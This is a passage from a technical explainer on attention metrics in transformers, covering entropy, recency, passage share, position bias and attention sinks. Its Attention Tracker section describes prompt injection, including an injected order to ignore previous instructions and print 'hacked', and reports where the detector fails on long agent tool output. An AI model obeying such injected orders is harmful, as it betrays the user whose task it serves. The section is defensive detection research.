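$$H = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{2} - m\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{2m} = \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln m$$

The table gives the values for 1,000 and 8,000 other tokens.

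| | 1,001 positions | 8,001 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 4.15 | 5.19 |
| Effective positions (Shannon) | 63 | 179 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2-Rényi entropy | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Effective positions (2-Rényi) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The head follows the same rule at both lengths, but Shannon entropy suggests that it became much more diffuse, while normalized entropy suggests that it became slightly more focused. The last four rows of the table show no change. Dividing by $\ln N$ removes the growth of the maximum entropy, but this head's entropy grows only half as fast as the maximum, so the division does not always make attention rows of different lengths comparable.

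The same problem is easier to see in a head that divides its weight equally among $k$ tokens and gives the rest exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) calculates the head's entropy as $\ln k$ at any length and its normalized entropy as $\ln k / \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of positions. With four tokens, the entropy is always 1.39 nats, but the normalized value falls from 0.20 at 1,000 positions to 0.15 at 8,000. Raw entropy is the better measure in this case because the head still divides its weight equally among four tokens.

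Ordinary softmax cannot produce exact zeros, so a head's attention also spreads out as the text grows unless the gaps between its scores widen. If all of a head's scores lie within a range of width $\Delta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\Delta}/n$, so the entropy is at least $\ln n - \Delta$. As the text grows, $\ln n$ grows without limit and $\Delta$ does not, so normalized entropy must approach 1. A token whose score is 5 higher than all the others receives 0.13 of the weight among 1,000 positions and 0.018 among 8,000. The head in the table kept its half share only because its preferred token's score lead grew from 6.9 to 9.0. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* uses this limit to argue for α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can assign exact zeros and so can keep the same weights when irrelevant tokens are added.

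A rise in entropy with length can mean three things: the head has changed its behavior, the same match between query and key now competes with more tokens, or the head gives the target the same share of attention but spreads the rest over more tokens. Measuring at a fixed length rules out the last two. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on sequences of different lengths by evaluating them all on texts of the same length, and repeats the comparison at several lengths. Models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy every time, and the number of visible positions cannot explain this result.

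### Averages over heads and rows

Entropy, like the maximum weight, depends on whether a researcher averages the heads before or after computing it. In the earlier example, where one head puts all its weight on "France" and the other on "capital", the mean entropy is 0, while the averaged row has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. With 32 heads on 32 different tokens, the mean entropy is still 0, but the entropy of the averaged row rises to $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ nats.

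The entropy of the heads' averaged attention row is never lower than the average of their entropies, because $-a \ln a$ is concave. The gap between the two measures how much the heads' attention distributions differ, and it is zero only when all the rows are identical. "High attention entropy in layer 20" can therefore describe 32 diffuse heads or 32 sharply focused heads with different targets. Reporting both numbers would distinguish these cases.

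Top-$k$ shares have the same weakness. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* avoids it by sorting and summing each row's weights separately before averaging. A share computed this way describes the typical head, but the heads could all attend to different tokens.

Averaging over query positions also hides how a head's entropy varies from one query to the next. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted each head's entropy against the query position. Some heads stayed below a tiny value such as 0.00001 nats throughout, which requires more than 0.999999 of the weight to be on a single position. Other heads' entropy rose and fell with the query. Suppose one of these heads has an entropy of 0 in half of its rows and 4 nats in the other half. Its mean is 2 nats, the same as for a head that has 2 nats in every row. The varying head's effective number of positions again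 depends on the order of operations. It is 7.4 if we take the exponential of the mean entropy, and 28 if we calculate the effective number for each row and then average.

The causal mask adds a smaller distortion. The first row has one visible position, so its entropy is always 0. The second row's entropy is at most $\ln 2$, and row $k$'s is at most $\ln k$. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over 2,048 tokens therefore has a mean entropy of 6.63 nats, although its last row has 7.62. Dividing the mean by $\ln 2048$ gives 0.87, even though the head is as diffuse as the mask permits. Dividing each row's entropy by its own maximum before averaging would give 1, but the first row is then zero divided by zero, so the programmer has to leave it out or choose a value for it.

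### The same name for different calculations

"Attention entropy" can refer to different quantities in different papers. One definition, reused in later papers, comes from Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. They wanted to stop hate-speech classifiers based on BERT from reacting to single words such as "women" or "Muslim", and reasoned that a model with high attention entropy uses more of the sentence. Before computing the entropy, they average the attention weights over the heads of a layer and apply a softmax to the result. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) follow the same procedure in *Should We Attend More or Less?*.

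The averaged weights already sum to 1, so the extra softmax isn't needed to make them a distribution, and it flattens them almost completely. Its inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so no output can be more than $e$ ≈ 2.72 times as large as another. The calculation below treats the example row as the average of a layer.

| Token | Attention weight | After another softmax |
|---|---|---|
| [BOS] | 0.60 | 0.197 |
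| France | 0.20 | 0.132 |
| Each of the six others | 0.033 | 0.112 |
| Entropy | 1.31 | 2.06 |

The maximum for eight positions is 2.08, so a row with 60 per cent of its weight on one token now looks almost uniform. Even a row with all its weight on one token would score 1.99. With 512 positions, the difference between attention to a single token and perfectly even attention shrinks to 0.002 nats. The additional softmax can also reverse a ranking. The three-token row from the earlier comparison has a lower Shannon entropy than the example row, but scores slightly higher after the additional softmax (2.064 against 2.057). For small inputs, the result depends mostly on the sum of squares, so it ranks rows much as 2-Rényi entropy does.

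These problems affect the reported values more than the training method. Attanasio and colleagues added the entropy to the training objective as a reward, and the flattened version is still highest when the averaged weights are equal. They tested how often the classifier ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one that mentioned the same identity term. On an English misogyny benchmark, training with the reward raised this share from 71 to 80 per cent. But because they average over heads before computing the entropy, a layer can also have high entropy when its heads each focus on different words. The improvement therefore doesn't show that individual heads attended to more context.

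Zayed and colleagues tested the reasoning behind the method by multiplying all attention scores in already trained models by a factor $\beta$ before the softmax. In the example row, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the entropy from 1.31 to 1.88 nats, and $\beta = 2$ would lower it to 0.43. They chose the factor that made the classifier fairest, meaning that its predictions changed least when they swapped the gender words in a sentence, as long as performance on validation data fell by less than 3 per cent. On a set of about 16,000 tweets labeled as sexist or not, the best factor was 0.5 for BERT, which raises entropy, and 4 for RoBERTa, a closely related model, which lowers it. Zayed and colleagues suggest that spreading attention more widely helps if the stereotyped words are among the few that the model already attends to, and hurts if it gives more weight to stereotyped words that previously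 had little. Shuffling the weights among the words would change which case applies without changing the entropy.

Smaller choices also change the value. Using base-2 instead of natural logarithms multiplies every entropy by 1.44. Attanasio and colleagues drop padding but keep BERT's special tokens, while Santiago Toledo and Martínez remove their model's special token and rescale the remaining weights. Removing [BOS] from the example row and rescaling raises normalized entropy from 0.63 to 0.82, and the effect is larger in heads where the first token is a strong attention sink.

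With a sliding window, normalized entropy depends on the choice of $N$. Under the four-token window described earlier, the example row has an entropy of 1.00. Dividing by the logarithm of the four visible positions gives 0.72, while dividing by the logarithm of all eight positions in the text gives 0.48. The full row had 0.63, so the window makes the head look more diffuse with $N = 4$ and more focused with $N = 8$.

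### Anchors and explorers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions on a reasoning model in the most detail, in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. For every token of a response, they averaged the attention weights in one middle layer over the heads and computed the normalized entropy. They call the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each response "anchors" and the 20% with the highest "explorers".

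They then counted how many positions each group needed to accumulate a fixed share of the attention weight. Anchors needed far fewer than explorers. This held for normalized entropy, raw entropy, raw entropy within the first 512 tokens of a response, and entropy computed from only the 256 largest weights. Some agreement is inevitable, since entropy and this count both measure how spread out the same row is. But the test shows that the choice among these definitions makes little difference to which tokens count as concentrated.

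When Li and colleagues grouped tokens by normalized entropy, anchors attended slightly farther back than explorers, but when they grouped them by raw entropy, explorers attended much farther back. They attribute part of this to context length. A token late in a response has more text before it, which raises its maximum raw entropy and gives it more distant tokens to attend to. Grouping by raw entropy therefore partly groups tokens by their position in the response. Within the first 512 tokens, where this effect is weaker, the gap in distance shrank considerably. Li and colleagues warn against treating attention entropy as a measure of locality, because a low-entropy token may concentrate its attention on a few positions that are near or far.

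They also compared attention entropy with output entropy and found a correlation of −0.19 over 97,995 response tokens. A straight-line relation with one therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in the other. At words such as "Maybe" and "Wait", the model could often have continued in many ways (high output entropy) while its averaged attention lay on few positions (low attention entropy). Words such as "divide" and "minus" often showed the opposite combination. In one response, the wrong character in "x-2=e" had high output entropy. Peaks of output entropy generally did not coincide with peaks of attention entropy, so a dashboard cannot use one measure in place of the other.

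Li and colleagues average over heads before computing the entropy, so their explorers may include tokens at which individual heads focus sharply on different places. The calculation also covers every visible position, including the first token. If most heads put their weight on that first token at some step, the token at that step counts as an anchor even though the heads may be doing little. Describing anchors as tokens with "sparse selective support" therefore goes beyond what the entropy shows, because entropy cannot distinguish heads that are selecting particular tokens from heads that are doing little.

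Most of the paper is about training. In one set of runs, Li and colleagues updated the model using only some of the tokens in each response. Training on a random fifth of the tokens reached an accuracy of 42.6, compared with 43.6 for all tokens. Training on anchors alone was stable but fell behind on the hardest problems. Training on explorers alone collapsed in five of eight runs, often into very short responses. The three runs that did not collapse averaged 12.3 on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 5.8 for training on all tokens, but this comparison favors explorers because it leaves out the collapsed runs.

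A further experiment kept all tokens but shifted the emphasis from low-entropy to high-entropy tokens during training. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.4 to between 37.2 and 37.4, depending on which of three layers was used to measure entropy. The reverse schedule reached 36.9, so most of the average gain did not depend on the order, although the reverse schedule did worse on AIME.

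These results show that the entropy of a token's attention is related to how useful that token's loss is for updating the model. A token left out of the loss stays in the text, and the model can still attend to it. None of these runs changed or deleted the positions that an anchor or explorer attended to, so they don't test whether the output relied on those positions. Li and colleagues similarly caution that attention entropy is a coordinate of "support structure" and should not be used alone to score a token's importance.

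### Concentration in good and bad models

If concentrated attention were a sign that a model processes text well, it should be rarer in models that fail. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, measured both attention concentration and model quality. They replaced standard attention with simpler versions in language models of equal size, about 500 million parameters, and trained each model on 15 billion tokens of text. For each layer, they computed the entropy and the Frobenius norm of the attention matrices. They rescaled both measures to the range of values they observed, so the results can be compared only within the study.

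In one replacement, called "Non-approximate", each position's score depends only on its own query and key, so it is the same for every later token that attends to that position. A model that used this mechanism in every layer had very low entropy and a high norm, with most heads putting nearly all their weight on a few tokens in the middle of the text. Its average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks was 39.3 per cent, compared with 39.9 per cent for random guessing and 51.9 per cent for the standard model. The standard model's uppermost layers were also highly concentrated. Low entropy therefore occurred both in a model that had learned almost nothing useful and in one that worked.

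The failed model's raw scores help explain its concentration. Some exceeded 1,000 in the last layers, and scores that large can put nearly all the weight on one position, whether or not it is a good match. When Xue and colleagues used the mechanism in only half of the layers and standard attention in the rest, the scores stayed below 10 and accuracy rose to 52.9 per cent, slightly above the standard model's. This mixed model performed well with some of its simplified layers concentrating their attention on the first token and others averaging broadly over the text.

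The failure also depended on the rest of the model's design. In a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 and trained on 45 billion tokens, the same mechanism worked in every layer. It reached 51.1 per cent, compared with 54.2 for standard attention. Xue and colleagues credit normalizing the queries and keys, which keeps the scores from growing so large.

Another variant is stronger evidence against reading concentration as focus. It computes queries and keys from one fixed passage of web text, so the attention weights are identical for every input, and only the value vectors come from the text that the model is processing. This model scored 50.0 per cent on the same seven tasks, 10.1 points above guessing, compared with 12.0 points above for the standard model. Its concentration indicators were also among the closest to those of standard attention in all layers. Someone who saw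 only its entropy could easily describe the model as focusing on a few important words, although its weights cannot respond to any word in the input. The fixed weights did reduce accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22.9 to 1.4 per cent.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contains a similar warning. It reports entropy alongside a recall test in which a model has to retrieve a value from a long text. Blind guessing scores 8.3 per cent, and naming any value that occurs in the text scores 25 per cent. Two of the four models scored 6.0 and 5.7 per cent because their linear attention lacked a correction that this kind of recall needs. The study still correctly lists their entropies as valid measurements of trained networks. Entropy can be calculated from any row of weights, even if the model fails at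 recall.

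## Recency and passage share: where the weights fall

Concentration measures ignore the order of the positions, so they cannot tell whether a head attends to the last sentence or to the first. Measures of location use that order. Mean attention distance multiplies each weight by how many tokens back its position lies, and adds up the results:

$$\bar d = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,(N-j)$$

Position $N$ is the current token, at distance 0. In the worked row at "city", [BOS] is seven tokens back and has a weight of 0.60, so it contributes 4.2 tokens to the mean distance. "France", three tokens back with a weight of 0.20, contributes 0.6, and the other six tokens together contribute 0.6. The mean distance is 5.4 tokens, compared with 3.5 for even weights. Most of that distance comes from the attention sink on [BOS], which makes the head seem to attend to distant tokens.

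A mean distance can also fall on a position that receives no weight. A head that puts half its weight on the current token and half on the token ten positions back has a mean distance of 5, the same as a head that puts all its weight on the token five positions back.

The share on the last $k$ tokens avoids this problem, but it depends on $k$. In the example row, the last three tokens hold 0.10 of the weight and the last four hold 0.30, because "France" is fourth from the end. Reporting the share for several values of $k$ would show such a jump.

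A third option is the average weight at a fixed offset. Xue and colleagues compute it for offsets of 0 to 3 tokens. For an offset of $n$ in a text of $L$ tokens, the average is

$$\frac{1}{L-n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{L} a_{i,\,i-n}$$

where $a_{i,\,i-n}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the position $n$ tokens before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1 at offset 1 and 0 at every other offset.

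All these values change with the length of the text. If a head spreads its weight evenly over $N$ positions, the mean distance is $(N-1)/2$ and the last-$k$ share is $k/N$. A head with no preference for recent text would therefore give the last 100 tokens 10 per cent of its weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1 per cent in a text of 10,000.

### The share of a passage

Engineers often want to know how much attention goes to a particular instruction or document. The passage share is the sum of the weights on its tokens, and it means little without a baseline. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 800 belong to a document and 50 to an instruction. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives the document 80 per cent, simply because the document is long. Dividing the passage share by the passage's share of the tokens corrects for this:

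$$\frac{\sum_{j\in S} a_j}{|S|/N}$$

$S$ is the set of positions in the passage and $|S|$ is their number. Uniform attention gives every passage a ratio of 1. If the document gets 0.70 of the attention and the instruction gets 0.15, their ratios are 0.88 and 3. The document has the larger share, but the average instruction token gets more than three times as much weight as the average document token.

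Choosing the baseline takes more care when the share is an average over many rows. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that, in models of about a million parameters, the first token received 31.6 per cent of the attention in 96-token texts and 12.6 per cent in 768-token texts. It compares these shares with $1/96$ and $1/768$ and concludes that the first token got about 30 times an even share in the short texts and 97 times in the long ones.

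But the short early rows inflate this average. Uniform attention under the causal mask would give the first token an average of 4.4 per cent at 96 tokens and 0.8 per cent at 768. The measured shares are about 7 and 16 times those baselines. The preference for the first token still grows with length, but it is much smaller than the paper suggests.

Uniform attention is a poor baseline for a passage at the end of the prompt if the head favors recent text regardless of its content. A better baseline is the share of attention that other passages of the same length receive in the same position.

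### Attention Tracker

The best-known use of a passage share is to detect prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in data that a model has to process. For example, a user asks for the sentiment of a sentence, and the sentence ends with an order to ignore previous instructions and print "hacked". *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) detects such attacks by measuring how much weight the last token of the prompt gives to the user's original instruction.

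For head $h$ in layer $l$, they add up the weights on the tokens of the instruction $I$ and call the sum $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$. They then average this over a selected set of heads $H_i$:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H_i}\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

The result is the "focus score", and the tool rejects a prompt if its score falls below a threshold. The score measures passage share rather than concentration, so its name is misleading next to the measures in the previous section. A head that spreads all its weight evenly over the instruction gets the same score as one that puts all its weight on a single word of the instruction.

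Choosing the heads takes a small experiment for each model. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, paired them with the instruction to say a random word, and made an attacked copy of each by appending an order to ignore that instruction and say something else. For every head, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the instruction's share over the normal ($N$) and the attacked ($A$) sentences. They kept the heads for which

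$$\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\,\sigma_A$$

with $k = 4$. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its weight on normal data and 0.30 under attack. With standard deviations of 0.03, the comparison is 0.48 against 0.42 and the head qualifies. With standard deviations of 0.05, it is 0.40 against 0.50 and the head fails, although the means are the same.

In Llama-3-8B, this rule kept 0.3 per cent of the heads, or about three of 1,024. The choice of heads made a large difference to the results, which Hung and colleagues report as AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random attacked prompt gets a lower focus score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On a public set of injection prompts from the company deepset, Llama-3-8B reached 0.986 with these heads, 0.821 with all heads, and 0.869 with the stricter $k = 5$.

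Across five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two benchmarks. Prompt-Guard, a detector that Meta trained for this task, scored 0.97 on one and 0.75 on the other. Hung and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B increasingly long data under the same instruction, and the focus score fell only slightly. If attention had been spread evenly across the tokens, the score would have fallen in proportion to the instruction's share of them, so the selected heads did favor the instruction on these prompts.

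Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the tests and added harder ones. They found that the public code computes a different score from the one in the paper. The code divides the instruction's share by the combined share of instruction and data, which leaves out all other tokens, such as chat-format markers. If an instruction and some data each get 0.20 of the weight, the paper's formula gives 0.20 and the code's gives 0.50. If the markers then take more weight and each share falls to 0.10, the paper's score halves and the code's does not change. The lookback ratio, an earlier measure for spotting wrong answers, uses a similar division between two parts of the text.

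Using the code's formula and heads chosen on the original synthetic sentences, Kawasaki and Lee got these averages over the same five models:

| Test set | Kind of prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | Short, single turn | 0.97 |
| LLMail-Inject | Emails to a simulated assistant | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | Output of software tools | 0.72 |
| AgentDojo | Long tool output in multi-step tasks | 0.57 |

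The AgentDojo result is close to chance because the scores of attacked and harmless prompts overlapped, though the exact figure is uncertain with only 51 samples. A general fall in scores on long prompts would make a fixed threshold useless, but it cannot explain this result, because AUROC only compares prompts within one test set.

Choosing new heads on AgentDojo's own training data raised the average only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee instead used the same shares to train a classifier that gives every head its own weight, positive or negative, and it reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo data. The attention rows in these long prompts therefore did contain a sign of the attack, but not the one that the focus score measures. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42 per cent of the heads gave the instruction a larger share under attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads on the assumption that attacks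 always draw attention away from the instruction. About a quarter of the model's heads did not keep a stable sign when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the small training set, so the direction for any single head is unreliable. The classifier also fell to 0.62 when they trained it on the synthetic sentences.

Hung and colleagues also attribute the success of injection attacks to the shift of attention, partly because the kinds of attack that succeeded more often also reduced the weight on the instruction more. That correlation does not establish the cause. An injected order may lower the instruction's share in three heads while other parts of the network determine which order the model follows. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to restore the weight on the original instruction and see whether the model obeys it again. A low score also does not prove that the attack worked, because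 a model can attend to an injected order and still refuse it.

### Why position matters even without content

Part of a model's preference for early or late text comes from its architecture and would appear whatever the text said. The table illustrates this with a text of three tokens and layers in which each token divides its attention weight evenly among the positions it can attend to. It tracks how much of each original token ends up in the vector at position 3. The middle column uses attention alone. In the right-hand column, each layer averages the token's own vector with the attention output, as a simple model of the residual stream.

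| Layers | Attention alone (tokens 1, 2, 3) | With half kept (tokens 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |

With attention alone, the first token gains influence in every layer. In a three-token sequence, the causal mask means that all three first-layer outputs contain token 1 but only one contains token 3, and the second layer then mixes those outputs. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this continues until the output comes entirely from the first token, provided the sizes of the query, key and value matrices stay within bounds. Softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero, so information from the first token can always reach later positions. A sliding window only slows this process.

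When each layer keeps half of the token's own vector, the last token has the most influence after two layers, the first has the second most, and the middle token has the least. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the balance between the token's own vector and the attention output vary from layer to layer. They prove that, under mild conditions on the attention weights, a stronger residual path moves influence towards recent tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a similar pattern for untrained models, with influence strong at both ends and weak in the middle.

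Herasimchyk and colleagues also compared their predictions with the measured influence of tokens in trained models, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory that models only attention.

Every attention row in the three-token example is even, so mean distance and the last-$k$ share would show no preference for any position in any layer. Yet after two layers, the first token has more than five times the influence of the last in the middle column. Position bias in the total flow of information is therefore a different quantity from recency in a head's weights, and the two can favor opposite ends of the sequence.

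Position encodings, which give the model each token's position, usually give more weight to recent text. The simplest kind, ALiBi, subtracts a constant $m$ from a token's score for every step back, so the weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{m}$ with each step. The more common rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues show that, for the slowest-rotating components, this also lowers the weight of distant tokens, though much more gently.

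The causal mask and the encoding then compete. For ALiBi without a residual path, Wu and colleagues calculate that the token with the most influence after $t$ layers lies about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

positions back. If the encoding halves the weight with each step back, $e^m$ is 2, and the most influential token lies about 6 positions back after 6 layers and 12 after 12. Each head still gives its largest weight to the nearest token, but a deeper stack draws more of its information from further away.

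Layer normalization also favors recent tokens. It rescales each vector to a standard length before the attention step. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, show how this produces a preference for recent tokens from the second layer on, even with no position encoding. A simplified version with even weights shows the mechanism. Suppose the original token vectors have length 1 and nothing in common, and the first layer replaces each one with the average of itself and all earlier vectors. The fourth token then compares itself with the three before it:

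| Compared with | Score without rescaling | Score with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Token 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Token 3 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Token 3 is an average of three vectors, all of which also went into token 4, while token 1 contains only one of them. Token 3 therefore has more in common with token 4, but averaging over more vectors also makes it shorter. The two effects cancel exactly, so tokens 1 and 3 get the same score. Rescaling undoes the shortening, and token 3 then scores higher.

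The size of the effect depends heavily on the vectors. Kim and colleagues simulated ten random tokens ten million times and calculated how often the nearer of two earlier tokens got the higher score in the second layer. With unrelated vectors of 64 numbers, it did so 50.00 per cent of the time, which is no measurable preference. When the vectors had a common component, as token vectors in trained models usually do, the nearer token scored higher 55.4 per cent of the time, or 54.6 per cent with a residual connection. For vectors of 16 numbers, these figures were 63.8 and 59.3 per cent.

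The simulation had no learned matrices, feed-forward layers or rotary encoding, so it doesn't show how much of the recency in a real model comes from normalization. It also doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues. As Herasimchyk and colleagues point out, Kim and colleagues study scores within one layer, while the drift towards the first token concerns influence that accumulates over many layers.

### How recency develops in training

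Architecture sets the initial positional biases, and training then gives individual heads much stronger ones. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, followed this process in GPT-2 models they trained from scratch. They put a dataset's 500 most frequent tokens in random order and repeated the sequence once. For each token in the second half, they recorded the pre-softmax attention scores for the tokens in the first half. Averaging over ten random orders removed most of the effect of word meaning, so the remaining pattern depended mainly on position.

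Induction heads are attention heads that search for the earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. To keep this behavior out of their recency measure, Mistry and colleagues selected induction heads, dropped all positions within 50 tokens of the match, and fitted a straight line to the scores at the remaining positions. A positive slope means that scores rise towards more recent text.

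In the smaller model, trained on Wikipedia articles, the average slope was zero at the start and 0.0001 after 500 training steps. It reached 0.0015 after 1,000 steps and 0.0032 after 3,000, then levelled off. Over 400 tokens, a slope of 0.003 adds up to a score difference of 1.2, which the softmax would turn into more than three times the weight. The initial slope of zero is consistent with GPT-2's use of learned position vectors, which are random before training.

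By the end of training on this dataset, heads near the input favored recent or early text, while heads near the output favored both recent tokens and tokens close to the match. On two larger sets of web text, many curves had bends that a straight line could not describe, and Mistry and colleagues did not report a slope for them. A single recency number would have hidden this difference between the models.

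They also trained versions of the smaller model with position vectors at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 times the normal strength. The strength affected the heads' recency, but perplexity stayed between 19.7 and 19.8. Average prediction error can therefore stay nearly the same while the attention pattern changes.

### Recency in behavior

Users notice whether a model finds a fact, which can depend on where the fact appears in the text. The behavioral recency gap measures this dependence without looking at attention. A tester places the same kind of evidence at different depths in a long text and asks a question at the end. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* defines the gap as the model's accuracy when the evidence is in the last quarter of the text minus its accuracy when the evidence is in the first quarter. If a model answers 80 per cent of the questions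 correctly when the evidence is late and 65 per cent when it is early, the gap is +15 percentage points.

Strong recency in attention need not make accuracy depend on where a fact appears in the context. Suppose 30 of a layer's 32 heads attend only to the last few words, and the other two attend to the relevant sentence wherever it is. The average attention distance is short, but accuracy can be the same at every depth. Accuracy can also be lower for early facts without strong recency, if a head attends to an early fact but later layers fail to use it.

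*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), the classic behavioral result, found that language models of that time answered best when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. Later studies found the same weakness when a question needed several facts, and a larger one in languages other than English.

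These results describe the models tested and should not be assumed to hold for current ones. Strong models now pass the simplest test, which hides one sentence in a long text, so newer benchmarks use several hidden facts or realistic documents. An overall score on such a benchmark does not show whether accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears. The technical report for Kimi K3, an open model with a window of a million tokens, gives benchmark scores but not the position-by-position measurements needed to calculate a recency gap. The paper that defines this gap proposes to test Kimi K3 and sets its criteria in advance. A gap within 5 points will count as even reading, and one beyond 15 points as uneven.

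So far, its own measurements cover only the very small models mentioned above, which it trained on texts of 96 tokens. It tested a standard model and one with a gate on each attention layer's output, which lets a head pass on almost nothing.

| Text length in tokens | Gap, standard model | Gap, gated model |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | −10.9 | −15.9 |
| 192 | +6.4 | −6.6 |
| 384 | +1.0 | +10.3 |
| 768 | +15.2 | +0.2 |

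At the training length, both models did better with early evidence, although the result for the standard model varied by 16.5 points between training runs. At eight times that length, the standard model did better with late evidence. These are weak measurements, because average accuracy was only 26 to 35 per cent, and naming any value from the text scores 25. They still show that the gap between early and late evidence can change sign with length, so a gap measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

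The gated model's gap at 768 tokens is only +0.2 because its accuracy is nearly the same in the first and last quarters of the text. Accuracy across the four quarters was 35.7, 25.7, 29.8 and 35.9 per cent, roughly the U shape reported in 2023, and the gap misses the dip in the middle. Between the first and last tenths, accuracy rises from about 22 to 50 per cent, a gap of 28 points. Each of those two figures rests on only 96 test sequences, so an error of about 10 points either way is likely, but the size of the gap still depends heavily on whether we compare quarters or tenths. The full profile is more informative than the difference between any two parts of it.

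Training data can also produce a position preference. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a small retrieval task in which the right answer always belonged to the first or the last item. The networks with position encodings later did worst on items in the middle. Networks trained with the answer equally often in every position did not show this pattern.

### Moving the passage

A head may put most of its weight on a passage near the end of the prompt because of the passage's content or because of its position. Moving the passage can separate these two causes. A simple version of this test uses two passages of equal length, one containing the answer and one about the weather, followed by a question. The researcher runs the prompt with the passages in both orders and records the head's weight on each position. The numbers below are invented.

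| Order | Weight on the early place | Weight on the late place |
|---|---|---|
| Answer early, weather late | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Weather early, answer late | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In either position, the answer passage gets 0.20 more weight than the weather passage, and either passage gets 0.30 more when it comes late than when it comes early. Both content and position therefore affect this head's weights, and position has the larger effect. A researcher who tested only the second order would see 0.60 on the answer and 0.10 on the weather, and would attribute the whole difference to content. With only the first order, the content of the weather passage would seem to draw more weight.

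If the weights depended only on the text, the two numbers would swap between the rows of the table, whereas both rows would be identical if the weights depended only on position. The test needs several replacement passages, because the weather report may happen to contain a word that the head weights heavily.

Wu and colleagues used the same idea to test behavior. They trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labeled items, then put the same item in two places with different labels, only one of which was correct. Swapping the correct label between the two places changed only its position, so the difference in accuracy measured the networks' preference. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position during training, deeper networks favored early positions more with every type of position encoding they tried. ALiBi and the rotary encoding both reduced this tendency.

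Measuring both attention and accuracy on the same prompts, with two passages in each order, shows whether they change together. If a head's weight stays on the later position while the model answers correctly in both orders, that head's recency is no reason to expect errors on early evidence. The passages must be the same length, because otherwise swapping them also changes how far other text is from the question. Even then, the swap changes more than position. The causal mask lets tokens in the later passage draw on the earlier one but not the reverse, so the same words have different key and value vectors in the two places.

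## Attention sinks: why an idle head can look focused

In the worked row at "city", the attention head puts 0.60 of its weight on [BOS], a marker that carries no information about France or its cities. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token in the text is relevant, and the sink that receives the spare weight usually has a short value vector. The head then adds little to the residual stream, but its row has a high peak and low entropy, like the row of a head focused on one relevant token.

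If an idle head puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over 1,000 words, its entropy is 0.54 nats, or 1.7 effective positions. A head that divides its weight equally between the two words that answer the question has a higher entropy of 0.69 nats, or 2 effective positions, so the idle head looks more focused by this measure.

### From "null attention" to attention sinks

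*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation of attention sinks back to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov called the pattern "null attention" and Clark and colleagues described something similar in BERT as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) cites Clark and colleagues for the large attention weights that models give to special tokens (in BERT, these include the separator between sentences) and punctuation.

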